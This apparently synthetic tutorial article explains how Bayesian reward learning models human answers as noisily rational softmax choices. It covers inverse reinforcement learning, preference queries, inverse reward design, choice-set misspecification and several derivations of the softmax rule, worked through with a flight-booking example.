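# Noisily rational models of human answers in Bayesian reward learning

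## Hidden reward weights and noisy answers: the background

Bayesian reward learning is a family of methods that a robot or software agent uses to work out what a person wants. The agent starts with many candidate descriptions of the person's preferences, each with a probability. It watches the person or asks them questions, and raises the probability of the candidates that fit the evidence. Since people make mistakes, the agent also needs a model of how their answers go wrong. The usual model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in value.

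Learning is necessary because people can seldom write their preferences down in a form that a machine can use. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that engineers in the same position adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right.

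Someone who adjusts a reward function by hand may correct only the errors they have seen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-shopping assistant. Its user, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). She first programs the assistant to minimise price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover over a $7 nonstop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant now picks the nonstop, and she considers the job done. None of its errors so far involved an overnight flight, so she hasn't thought to penalise those, an omission that one well-chosen question would have exposed. The next time the assistant shops, it buys a red-eye.

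### Features and weights

The person judges a trajectory, which is a finite sequence of states and actions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a household robot picking up plates from a kitchen table, where one trajectory is one complete reach, with every position and movement along the way. For Alice's assistant, a trajectory is a single step, the purchase of one flight.

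Features are numbers computed from a trajectory, one for each thing the person might care about. The reward weights, written w, are the hidden numbers saying how much the person cares about each feature. The usual assumption is that the reward of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum of its features Φ(ξ):

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

The agent can compute the features itself, so it only needs to learn the weights, a short list of numbers, to learn the reward function. Alice's weights, in dollars, are −1 for each dollar of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a red-eye. An $8 nonstop daytime flight has reward −8. A $6 nonstop red-eye has reward −6 − 3 = −9, so she prefers the more expensive flight by a margin of 1.

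Robotics uses the same set-up with physical features. In one scene, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The features are the horizontal distances to the laptop and to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays, each summed over the states of the path. The paper also caps the length of the weight vector at 1, which bounds the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight would leave the order of the options unchanged.

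A weighted sum is fairly flexible because a feature can be any function of the trajectory, such as a squared distance, but it is still a simplification. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reasonably describes linear rewards as a standard, tractable baseline. Small departures from linearity need not greatly reduce performance. Abbeel and Ng showed that, for their own algorithm, the resulting loss is at most on the order of the largest error in the linear approximation. A missing feature can be more serious. If the list omits red-eyes, the agent has no weight to represent Alice's opinion of them.

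### Bayes' rule

The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible weights. Before an answer arrives it is the prior, and afterwards it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

The new probability of a set of weights is its old probability times the likelihood, divided by P(answer). The likelihood is the probability of the answer if those weights were the true ones. P(answer) is the probability of the answer averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The update shifts probability toward weights under which the answer was more likely.

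Assumptions about human behaviour enter only through the likelihood, which has to come from a response model, a rule giving the probability of each possible answer under each possible set of weights. With enough answers, the agent may still recover from a vague prior and crude features. But if the response model assigns an answer zero probability under some weights and the human gives that answer, multiplying the prior by the likelihood permanently rules out those weights.

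### Learning from behaviour, and the trouble with perfect choice

Many of the methods come from inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns high reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, given a model of the environment. The idea goes back to control theory in the 1960s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, whose algorithms take "observed, optimal behavior" as input.

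Even when the observed behaviour is perfect, a large set of reward functions fits it. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and chose among the candidates with a heuristic that preferred rewards that separated the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives.

Imperfect behaviour causes a different problem. If the person always chooses the best option, each choice strictly constrains the weights, which must give the chosen option at least as much reward as every rejected option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe how, for linear rewards, comparing two trajectories divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the agent discards everything on one side.

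Suppose the assistant offers Alice the $8 daytime flight and the $6 red-eye, and she misreads the departure time and picks the red-eye. Every set of weights that ranks the daytime flight higher, including her true weights, drops to probability zero, and later correct answers cannot restore them. Even if she answers the same question correctly the next day, the assistant cannot recover her true red-eye penalty of $3. With the weight on price held at −1, the only penalty compatible with both answers is $2, at which the two flights tie.

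Some early methods worked around this by penalising each violated constraint instead of forbidding violations. Abbeel and Ng did not require a perfect expert either, but they guaranteed only the quality of the learned behaviour and noted that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. For an agent that must infer the weights themselves and accurately measure its uncertainty about them, the natural solution is a likelihood that allows for human error.

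The crudest such likelihood uses a fixed error rate. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) first assumes that the user always picks the better of two paths. It then relaxes this assumption because the user may care about features that the model lacks, or may be unsure when the paths are similar. The user now picks the better path with a constant probability p. This removes the zero likelihoods if p is below 1, but it also makes Alice as likely to err over a difference of one cent as over one of a hundred dollars.

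In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tied the chance of a choice to its value. They were working with demonstrations, in which an expert moves through a series of states s and takes an action a in each. The immediate reward is a poor guide to the quality of an action, since a good first step may earn nothing until later. They therefore used the action value Q(s, a), the total reward the expert could collect by taking action a now and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted. The probability of each demonstrated action is proportional to

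exp(α × Q(s, a))

where α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, as opposed to exploring, and that the expert's way of choosing does not change over time. Under the second assumption the probabilities of the separate actions simply multiply, and Bayes' rule turns the product into a posterior over reward functions.

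Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method dealt with both difficulties. A distribution can represent many rewards that fit equally well, and a bad action lowers the probability of the true reward without reducing it to zero. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs, in which the expert is optimal, the whole policy is known, and the agent reports only the single most probable reward under a particular prior. They compared the two methods on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts that fell somewhat short of optimal, one because it had stopped learning early and the other because it planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward, and the behaviour it recommended lost less reward. Because the experts were simulated, the results are evidence that the method tolerates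 those two kinds of imperfection, but they provide little evidence about people.

### From demonstrations to questions

This reasoning does not require the evidence to be a demonstration. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) recast the inverse problem as preference elicitation, the general task of finding out what someone wants. They reported that they could determine an agent's preferences accurately even when the observed behaviour was suboptimal by those preferences.

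Researchers also had practical reasons to start asking questions. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that many people cannot easily demonstrate the motion they want from an arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle to give a trajectory a numerical score. Saying which of two trajectories is better is easier. Such a question, with its set of possible answers, is called a query. According to Jeon and colleagues, Rachel Holladay and colleagues applied the noisy-choice likelihood to comparisons in 2016, in a system that chose its own queries. Sadigh and colleagues then synthesised queries from scratch, and Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network. Mindermann and colleagues ask the user to choose among candidate reward functions instead of trajectories, and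 score each by the behaviour it would produce.

Switching from demonstrations to comparisons also made the likelihood easier to compute, because it depends only on the two options shown on the screen rather than on everything the person might have done.

### The softmax rule

For a choice between two options, A and B, the standard response model is

P(A) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

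The number β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. (It does the work of Ramachandran and Amir's α.) Dividing top and bottom by exp(β R(A)) gives an equivalent form,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

which shows that only the gap between the two rewards matters. Adding $100 to both fares would not change Alice's chances of choosing either flight.

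At β = 1, her $3 aversion to red-eyes means that she picks the daytime flight with probability 0.50 when the red-eye is $3 cheaper, because the two rewards are then equal. When the red-eye is $2 cheaper, the daytime flight's reward is higher by 1 and she picks it with probability 0.73. When the prices are equal, its reward is higher by 3 and the probability is 0.95.

With K options the denominator has K terms:

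P(option i) = exp(β R(i)) / (exp(β R(1)) + … + exp(β R(K)))

Suppose Alice can choose the $8 daytime flight, the $6 red-eye or a $6 daytime flight with one stop, with rewards of −8, −9 and −11. At β = 1, the softmax rule gives these choices probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Other literatures call this rule Boltzmann-rational choice or the logit model, and several different arguments lead to it.

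Developers train chatbots using reward models based on the same formula. A human labeller picks the better of two replies, and a neural network supplies the rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain this connection in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* and call the two-option case the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so each of the K options has probability 1/K whatever its reward. Answers are then pure noise, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 (split equally if several options tie for best), and the model approaches perfect choice, with its strict constraints.

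Alice's misreading illustrates a case between the extremes. Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses and starts by giving them equal probability. The true one is that Alice would pay $3 extra to avoid a red-eye, and the false one is that she does not mind red-eyes. She wrongly picks the $6 red-eye over the $8 daytime flight. At β = 1, that answer has probability 0.27 under the true hypothesis and 0.88 under the false one, so the probability of the true hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent. A correct answer to a second question of the same kind raises it to 65 per cent.

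With a larger β, the same slip counts more heavily against the true weights. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. At β = 10, Alice's error has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under her true weights. If she actually misreads one listing in fifty, the assistant will treat an ordinary slip as near-conclusive evidence that she does not mind flying overnight.

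## Describing an answer as a choice among options

The softmax rule needs a list of options and a reward for each. When Alice picks between two flights, both are on the screen. People also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm aside, scold it or switch it off, but these acts come with no list of alternatives and have no reward of their own. Jeon and colleagues proposed a common way to describe all of them, which they call reward-rational choice. It has two ingredients. The choice set, C, contains everything the person could have done. The grounding, ψ, maps each option in C to a behaviour of the robot, whose reward the agent can compute. The response model is then the softmax rule applied to the grounded options:

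P(c | w, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could stand for several trajectories, R(ψ(c)) is their expected reward.

### From comparisons to off-switches

In a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories shown, and each trajectory represents itself. Picking one of K trajectories works the same way, with all K in the choice set.

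*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is unsure what a human wants and a human who is somewhat rational, and shows that such a robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to a robot partway through a task. The human's options are to press the switch or do nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was going to take, while pressing the switch corresponds to the path so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time.

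Suppose a household robot is about to take two steps across a rug to reach a goal worth 4. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses about how much the person dislikes each step on the rug, a penalty of 1 or a penalty of 5. The person presses the switch just before the rug, where standing still earns 0. Both options share the path up to that point, so its reward cancels out. If the penalty is 1, continuing would have earned 4 − 2 = 2, and at β = 1 the press had a probability of 0.12. If the penalty is 5, continuing would have earned 4 − 10 = −6, and the press had a probability of 0.998. The press therefore raises the probability of the stronger dislike from 50 to 89 per cent.

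A person giving a demonstration isn't shown a list of options, so the modeller assumes that they chose from all the trajectories they could have performed. Each trajectory again stands for itself. Ramachandran and Amir's model instead treats the demonstration as a series of choices among the actions available in each state.

The modeller has similar freedom with a push on a robot's arm. One description puts every possible push in the choice set and maps each one to the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the position the arm was pushed to. Another has just two options, the original path and the corrected one. The first description gives the robot more information from the same event, because the robot also learns from the fact that the person didn't push harder or in another direction. This inference is correct only if the person would have pushed differently under other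 preferences.

Jeon and colleagues give similar descriptions for several less obvious sources of evidence:

| What the person does | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | The instructions the robot can interpret | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward, punish | Reward: what the robot did. Punish: what the person expected it to do |
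| Leaves a room in some state | The states the room could be in | The past human behaviour that could have led to that state |

The choice set matters even when the answer is a plain sentence. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. If the choice set includes that instruction, then under the softmax rule the fact that they didn't give it is evidence that they wanted something else.

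Ratings are harder to describe as choices among options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six kinds of feedback in this form and maps a rating to the trajectory that the person rated. Scores of 2 and 9 then stand for the same trajectory, so the softmax rule alone would make them equally likely under any weights. A usable model of ratings also needs a rule connecting scores to rewards.

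Once each kind of feedback has a likelihood, the agent can combine the feedback by multiplying the likelihoods, if the signals are independent given the weights. Each kind can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give, so someone who hits the off-switch has decided against a gentle correction.

The choice set also affects how much one answer can reveal about the reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds of feedback from a perfect teacher, which corresponds to the limit of very large β. With five pieces of feedback of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most reward weights, because each one shows that a path is better than many alternatives, and emergency stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons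 did best, since they can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration only shows that one path is better than others from the same starting point. Larian and colleagues also proved that some ambiguity can remain even after unlimited feedback in one environment. If no two available trajectories differ in some feature, no answer about them can reveal that feature's weight.

### Why an implied choice set is riskier

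The agent knows which terms belong in the denominator when it displays the options itself, but with a demonstration it has to guess which options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an implied choice set lets the agent learn from a person's search through far more options than anyone could display, but the inference may suffer if the agent gets the set wrong.

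Suppose Alice books a flight for herself. Her phone shows two red-eyes, at $6 and $9, and she takes the cheaper one. Her choice is no evidence of whether she minds red-eyes, because at β = 1 it has probability 0.95 whether her penalty for them is $3 or zero. Now suppose the assistant wrongly believes that she also saw a $7 daytime flight. It computes a probability of 0.12 for her choice if the penalty is $3 and 0.71 if it is zero. The probability it assigns to her true penalty, $3, then falls from 50 to 14 per cent. This error comes entirely from including a flight she never saw, since Alice made no mistake and the assistant's reward function and β may both be right.

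### A reward function as an answer

People who write a reward function by hand also make a choice, and they may choose badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function a designer writes, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true one. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and doesn't think about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava, and the robot may drive into it when it later encounters some.

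The choice set here is all the proxy rewards the engineer might have written. The grounding is the behaviour that each would produce in the training environment, because that is where she checked the result. Write w̃ for the weights of her proxy and Φ̃(w̃) for the average features of the resulting behaviour. The likelihood is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · Φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · Φ̃(w′)) over every proxy w′ she could have written, or an integral if the proxies form a continuous range.

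The proxy determines the behaviour, which is then evaluated with the true weights w. There was no lava in training, so the lava feature is zero in every Φ̃. The true lava weight therefore does not affect the likelihood, and the agent's belief about it stays at the prior. Reading the proxy literally would instead set the lava weight to whatever the engineer wrote.

The normalising constant Z(w) is hard to compute because, for each of its terms, the agent must solve a planning problem to work out how a robot would behave under a different proxy. Z(w) also does not cancel in Bayes' rule, because it depends on w. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable because both the likelihood and the posterior have normalising constants that are hard to compute.

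Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent computes how it would behave under the proxy, then proceeds as if it had observed β demonstrations with the same average features, where a larger β represents greater trust in the designer.

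The experimenters tested the method in a grid world whose training map had only dirt and grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. The robot sampled reward weights from its belief and planned for the worst case among them. It largely avoided the lava in the simple version. Even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, it did better than a robot that took the proxy literally. The gain was smaller when the proxy was defined on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. No human designers took part, and the experimenters set the proxies themselves, some of them at random.

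In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot multiplied the likelihoods. In studies with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm, writing separate functions took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one function for all the environments. It also cut regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward, by 69.8 per cent. Separate functions still gave lower regret when Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single function, so part of the benefit came from splitting up the task. However, they showed participants the path that the robot should take. The studies therefore tested whether people can find weights that produce a given behaviour, which is easier than working out what they want.

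### Asking about small sets of reward functions

Inverse reward design learns only from the proxy reward the designer picks. If a perfect designer picks the best of 1,000 proxies, the choice reveals which one is best but nothing about the order of the other 999. Similarly, Alice's hand-written reward led to the $7 nonstop flight but didn't reveal that she dislikes red-eyes.

In Active Inverse Reward Design, Mindermann and colleagues replace the one large choice with a series of small ones. The assistant might offer Alice two reward functions, one that would buy the $6 red-eye and one that would buy the $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her answer shows how she feels about flying overnight. The likelihood is the same as before, except that the choice set is now explicit and Z(w) has only as many terms as the query has options. The agent can also plan the behaviour for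 a pool of candidate proxies in advance, so it doesn't have to plan while the person waits.

Mindermann and colleagues tried two kinds of query. A discrete query offers a short list of complete reward functions. These may be hard to compare if they differ in many weights, so a feature query fixes most of the weights and asks the person to set the remaining one, two or three. Mindermann and colleagues imagine sliders that show how the behaviour changes. To keep the choice set finite, the agent considers nine possible values when one weight is free, five for each of two free weights, or three for each of three, which gives 27 combinations. In both kinds of query, the agent looks for the question with the highest expected information gain.

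The experiments used two simulated domains. In one, an assistant chose among 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. In the other, a robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, including "hot" ones worth approaching and "cold" ones worth avoiding. The agent usually considered a million candidate reward functions, few enough for it to compute its belief exactly. It asked 20 queries in one training environment, and the experimenters measured regret in 100 new ones.

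Small queries, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers, although larger queries did better on the first question. For this comparison, Mindermann and colleagues cut the candidates to 10,000, because the full method has to sum over all of them. Actively chosen queries with five options did substantially better than random ones. The agent built these queries one option at a time, and they matched the best of 10,000 random queries with much less computation.

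Feature queries also worked when the true reward contained products of features, even though the queries offered only weighted sums. They can work in this case because the answers are evidence about behaviour, and the agent can evaluate behaviour under any kind of reward. But when the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident in its belief and its regret stayed high.

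A program, not a person, answered all of these queries. It used the same softmax model that the agent used for inference, with β = 0.5 in both, so the agent's response model was correct by construction. The answers were also less noisy than 0.5 may suggest. The weights ranged from −9 to 9 over 20 features, so two random flights would typically differ in reward by about 20. At β = 0.5, the chance of picking the worse of two such flights is less than one in 10,000. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that people answer long queries as accurately as short ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

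Liampas (2023) later ran a longer simulation of the method in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, using a way of choosing queries that took less computation. Performance came close to optimal after about 50 queries, but the agent never fully recovered the true reward. Liampas attributes this to the use of a single environment, which is consistent with Larian and colleagues' proof. When the simulated person answered the same query separately in ten environments, the ten answers were enough to find the reward. Liampas doubts that real people would find such queries easy, because they would have to imagine the behaviour that each set of weights produces. Showing them the resulting trajectories would help.

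### When the assumed choice set is wrong

A person can overlook an option even when it is in plain view. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they only notice its flashy packaging, although a cheaper pack with more peanuts is available. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

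To measure the harm from assuming the wrong choice set, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths across four grid worlds with lava. Each simulated person gave the best path in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret is the reward lost relative to a robot that knew the right set. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to move the robot's belief towards the truth.

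The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. Average regret was close to zero when the best path was in both sets. Freedman and colleagues proved that it is exactly zero in expectation if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. When the best path was only in the robot's set, average regret was 0.228 if that set also included everything the person could do, and 2.059 if it left out some of the person's options. A few very bad cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, account for much of the last figure.

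These disasters can happen when the person's demonstration is the worst path in the robot's set. In one example, the person could only choose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a larger set when in doubt, so that the robot is less likely to leave out the person's real alternatives.

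Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a robot err towards underestimating the choice set, the options it assumes were available to the person. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least 75 per cent of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have shown any trajectory, including ones that spill nothing, it concludes that they wanted to spill. They prove that, with a perfectly rational teacher, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing.

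They also claim that overestimating the set makes a robot overconfident, whereas in Freedman and colleagues' simulations a larger assumed set tended to make it underconfident. The proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly, so an extra option can only rule out more rewards. With finite β, an extra option can also make the robot's belief less certain. If the new option also has a high reward under the leading hypothesis, the person's actual choice becomes weaker evidence for that hypothesis.

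A robot can't wait for people to reveal their limits, because people try to give good demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that, at β = 5, someone who can either tilt the cup or flip it over has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the flip in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding small random errors to the demonstration or by looking for similar paths that need fewer joystick inputs or fewer changes of input. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

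Ten students tested this method on a real robot arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The robot estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than with a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything. The study was small, and Jonnavittula and Losey had designed every task so that participants couldn't demonstrate what they wanted, which should favour a method that accounts for limits on what people can demonstrate.

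The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different mistakes. The disasters Freedman and colleagues describe occur only when the robot leaves out worse options that the person might have chosen, and Jonnavittula and Losey's method deliberately includes such options. The recommendations differ over the better options. Leaving these out of the robot's set discards evidence if the person could have chosen them, but including them makes a lack of skill look like a preference if the person couldn't, as with the coffee.

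## Where the softmax rule comes from and what it assumes

The softmax rule is one of many formulas that make better options more likely to be chosen. Researchers have derived it from a condition on choice probabilities, a theory of noisy judgement, a principle for modelling under ignorance and a theory in which thinking takes effort. All four derivations lead to the same probabilities, but they give β different meanings, and not all of them describe how people choose.

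### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition that choice probabilities ought to satisfy. Write p(a, A) for the probability that a person picks option a from the set A. If B is a smaller set inside A and contains a, the axiom requires that

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. Picking a from the full list is then as likely as first narrowing the list to B and then picking a from B. Alice's three flights have rewards of −8, −9 and −11. At β = 1 she picks one of the two nonstops with probability 0.965, and between those two she picks the daytime flight with probability 0.731. The product is 0.705, which is also the softmax probability of the daytime flight among all three.

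If no probability is zero, the axiom is equivalent to a statement about odds, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out: the odds of a against b are the same whatever else is available. The general formula follows quickly. Take any option r as a yardstick and let v(a) be the odds of a against r. The odds of a against b are then v(a)/v(b) in every choice set, and since the probabilities must sum to one,

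p(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over every b in A)

Luce's theorem allows v to be any positive number, whether or not it depends on reward. The exponential comes from a further assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap between their rewards. Let f(x) be the odds when the gap is x. If a's reward exceeds b's by x and b's exceeds c's by y, the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, f(x) = exp(βx).

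On this account, β sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the odds of a choice. At β = 1, each extra dollar of advantage multiplies Alice's odds of picking the better flight by about 2.7. The axiom does not explain why she sometimes picks the worse one.

### Maximising a noisy value

A theory of her mistakes is older than the axiom. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that people always pick the option that seems best, but that how good an option seems varies from moment to moment. The person sees R(i) + gᵢ, the true reward of option i plus a random error, and takes the largest. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. The softmax rule follows if they are instead independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale 1/β:

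P(g < x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

For two options, the person picks A when g_B − g_A is less than the reward gap x = R(A) − R(B). To find the probability, fix g_A at some value z, take the chance that g_B is below z + x, and average over z:

P(A) = ∫ β exp(−βz) exp(−exp(−βz)) × exp(−exp(−β(z + x))) dz

Substituting t = exp(−βz) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−βx))) over t from 0 to infinity, so

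P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

This is the logistic function, and so the two-option softmax rule. With more options, the same substitution gives the full rule.

Here β measures how precisely the person judges value. The Gumbel variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* implies that each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 1, Alice's impression of a flight's value to her is typically off by about $1.28.

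Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gave a reason beyond convenience for using the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a guest can have a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk. If the host instead sets out five identical servings of each, and the guest may still take only one, the chance of choosing coffee presumably shouldn't change. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this for any number of servings. Yellott also proved that no other errors of this kind reproduce Luce's axiom once people choose among three or more options, although some other distributions do for pairs alone.

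The softmax rule can apply even if each person's choices are deterministic. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists treated individual choice as inherently random, while the economist Daniel McFadden, who developed the model for economics in 1974, treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) points out that one person whose tastes fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes, each asked once.

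The two readings have different consequences when an agent questions the same person repeatedly. If Alice's errors are independent, asking again averages them out. If the "error" is her settled dislike of an airline that is missing from the feature list, she will give the same answer every time, and an agent that multiplies the likelihoods will count one piece of evidence many times.

### Maximum entropy

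Jeon, Milli and Dragan start from what a modeller knows, which may be very little. They suppose that a person chooses reasonably well but not always optimally, so their average reward falls short of the best available by some amount δ. Many distributions over choices have that average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, because any other would build in information that the modeller doesn't have.

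Write pᵢ for the probability of option i. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the average reward Σ pᵢ R(i) equals R_max − δ. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint gives the Lagrangian

L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + β(Σ pᵢ R(i) − R_max + δ) + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + β R(i) + μ = 0, so pᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β R(i))

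The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option, and its value is set by the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the softmax rule, which is the maximum because entropy is concave.

β is now the multiplier on the reward constraint, and δ determines it. For Alice's three flights, choosing at random costs her $1.33 on average compared with always taking the best, which corresponds to β = 0. At β = 1 the average shortfall is 36 cents, and at β = 2 it is 13 cents. A shortfall above $1.33 requires a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse options.

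The β that corresponds to a given average shortfall δ also depends on the options. If Alice chooses between only the two nonstops and still falls short by 36 cents on average, her β is about 0.55 instead of 1. An agent that uses the same β for every query therefore makes an assumption that the maximum-entropy argument doesn't support.

### Paying to think

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun derived the rule in 2013 by treating deliberation as a cost. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the idea: an agent starts with some initial tendency to choose each option, and pays for every departure from it. Write qᵢ for the initial probabilities. The agent picks its final probabilities to maximise

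Σ pᵢ R(i) − (1/β) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The second sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p has moved from q. The same calculus as before gives pᵢ proportional to qᵢ exp(β R(i)), which is the softmax rule if the agent starts out indifferent, with every qᵢ equal.

The penalty for each unit of deliberation is 1/β. Suppose Alice is choosing between the two nonstops, whose rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. Compared with tossing a coin, making certain of the better flight would raise her expected reward by 0.50, but the deliberation would incur a penalty of 0.69. Choosing the better flight with the softmax probability of 0.73 raises her expected reward by 0.23 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, so she does better by accepting some chance of a mistake.

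Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived a closely related formula in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their decision-maker doesn't know the rewards and has to spend effort to learn about them. Each qᵢ is then how often the person chooses option i, averaged over the situations they might face, and it follows from the optimisation instead of being assumed. The formula reduces to the plain softmax rule when the options look alike before the person learns anything about them.

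### Red buses and blue buses

However the softmax rule is derived, its choice probabilities depend only on the gap in reward. At β = 1, Alice picks the worse of two flights 27 per cent of the time when the gap is $1, whether the flights differ in a dozen ways that net out at $1 or are the same seat on the same plane at two prices. But almost nobody would knowingly pay more for the same seat. In terms of noisy values, Alice would misjudge the flight in the same way for both tickets, so her errors would cancel, but the rule assumes that the errors are independent.

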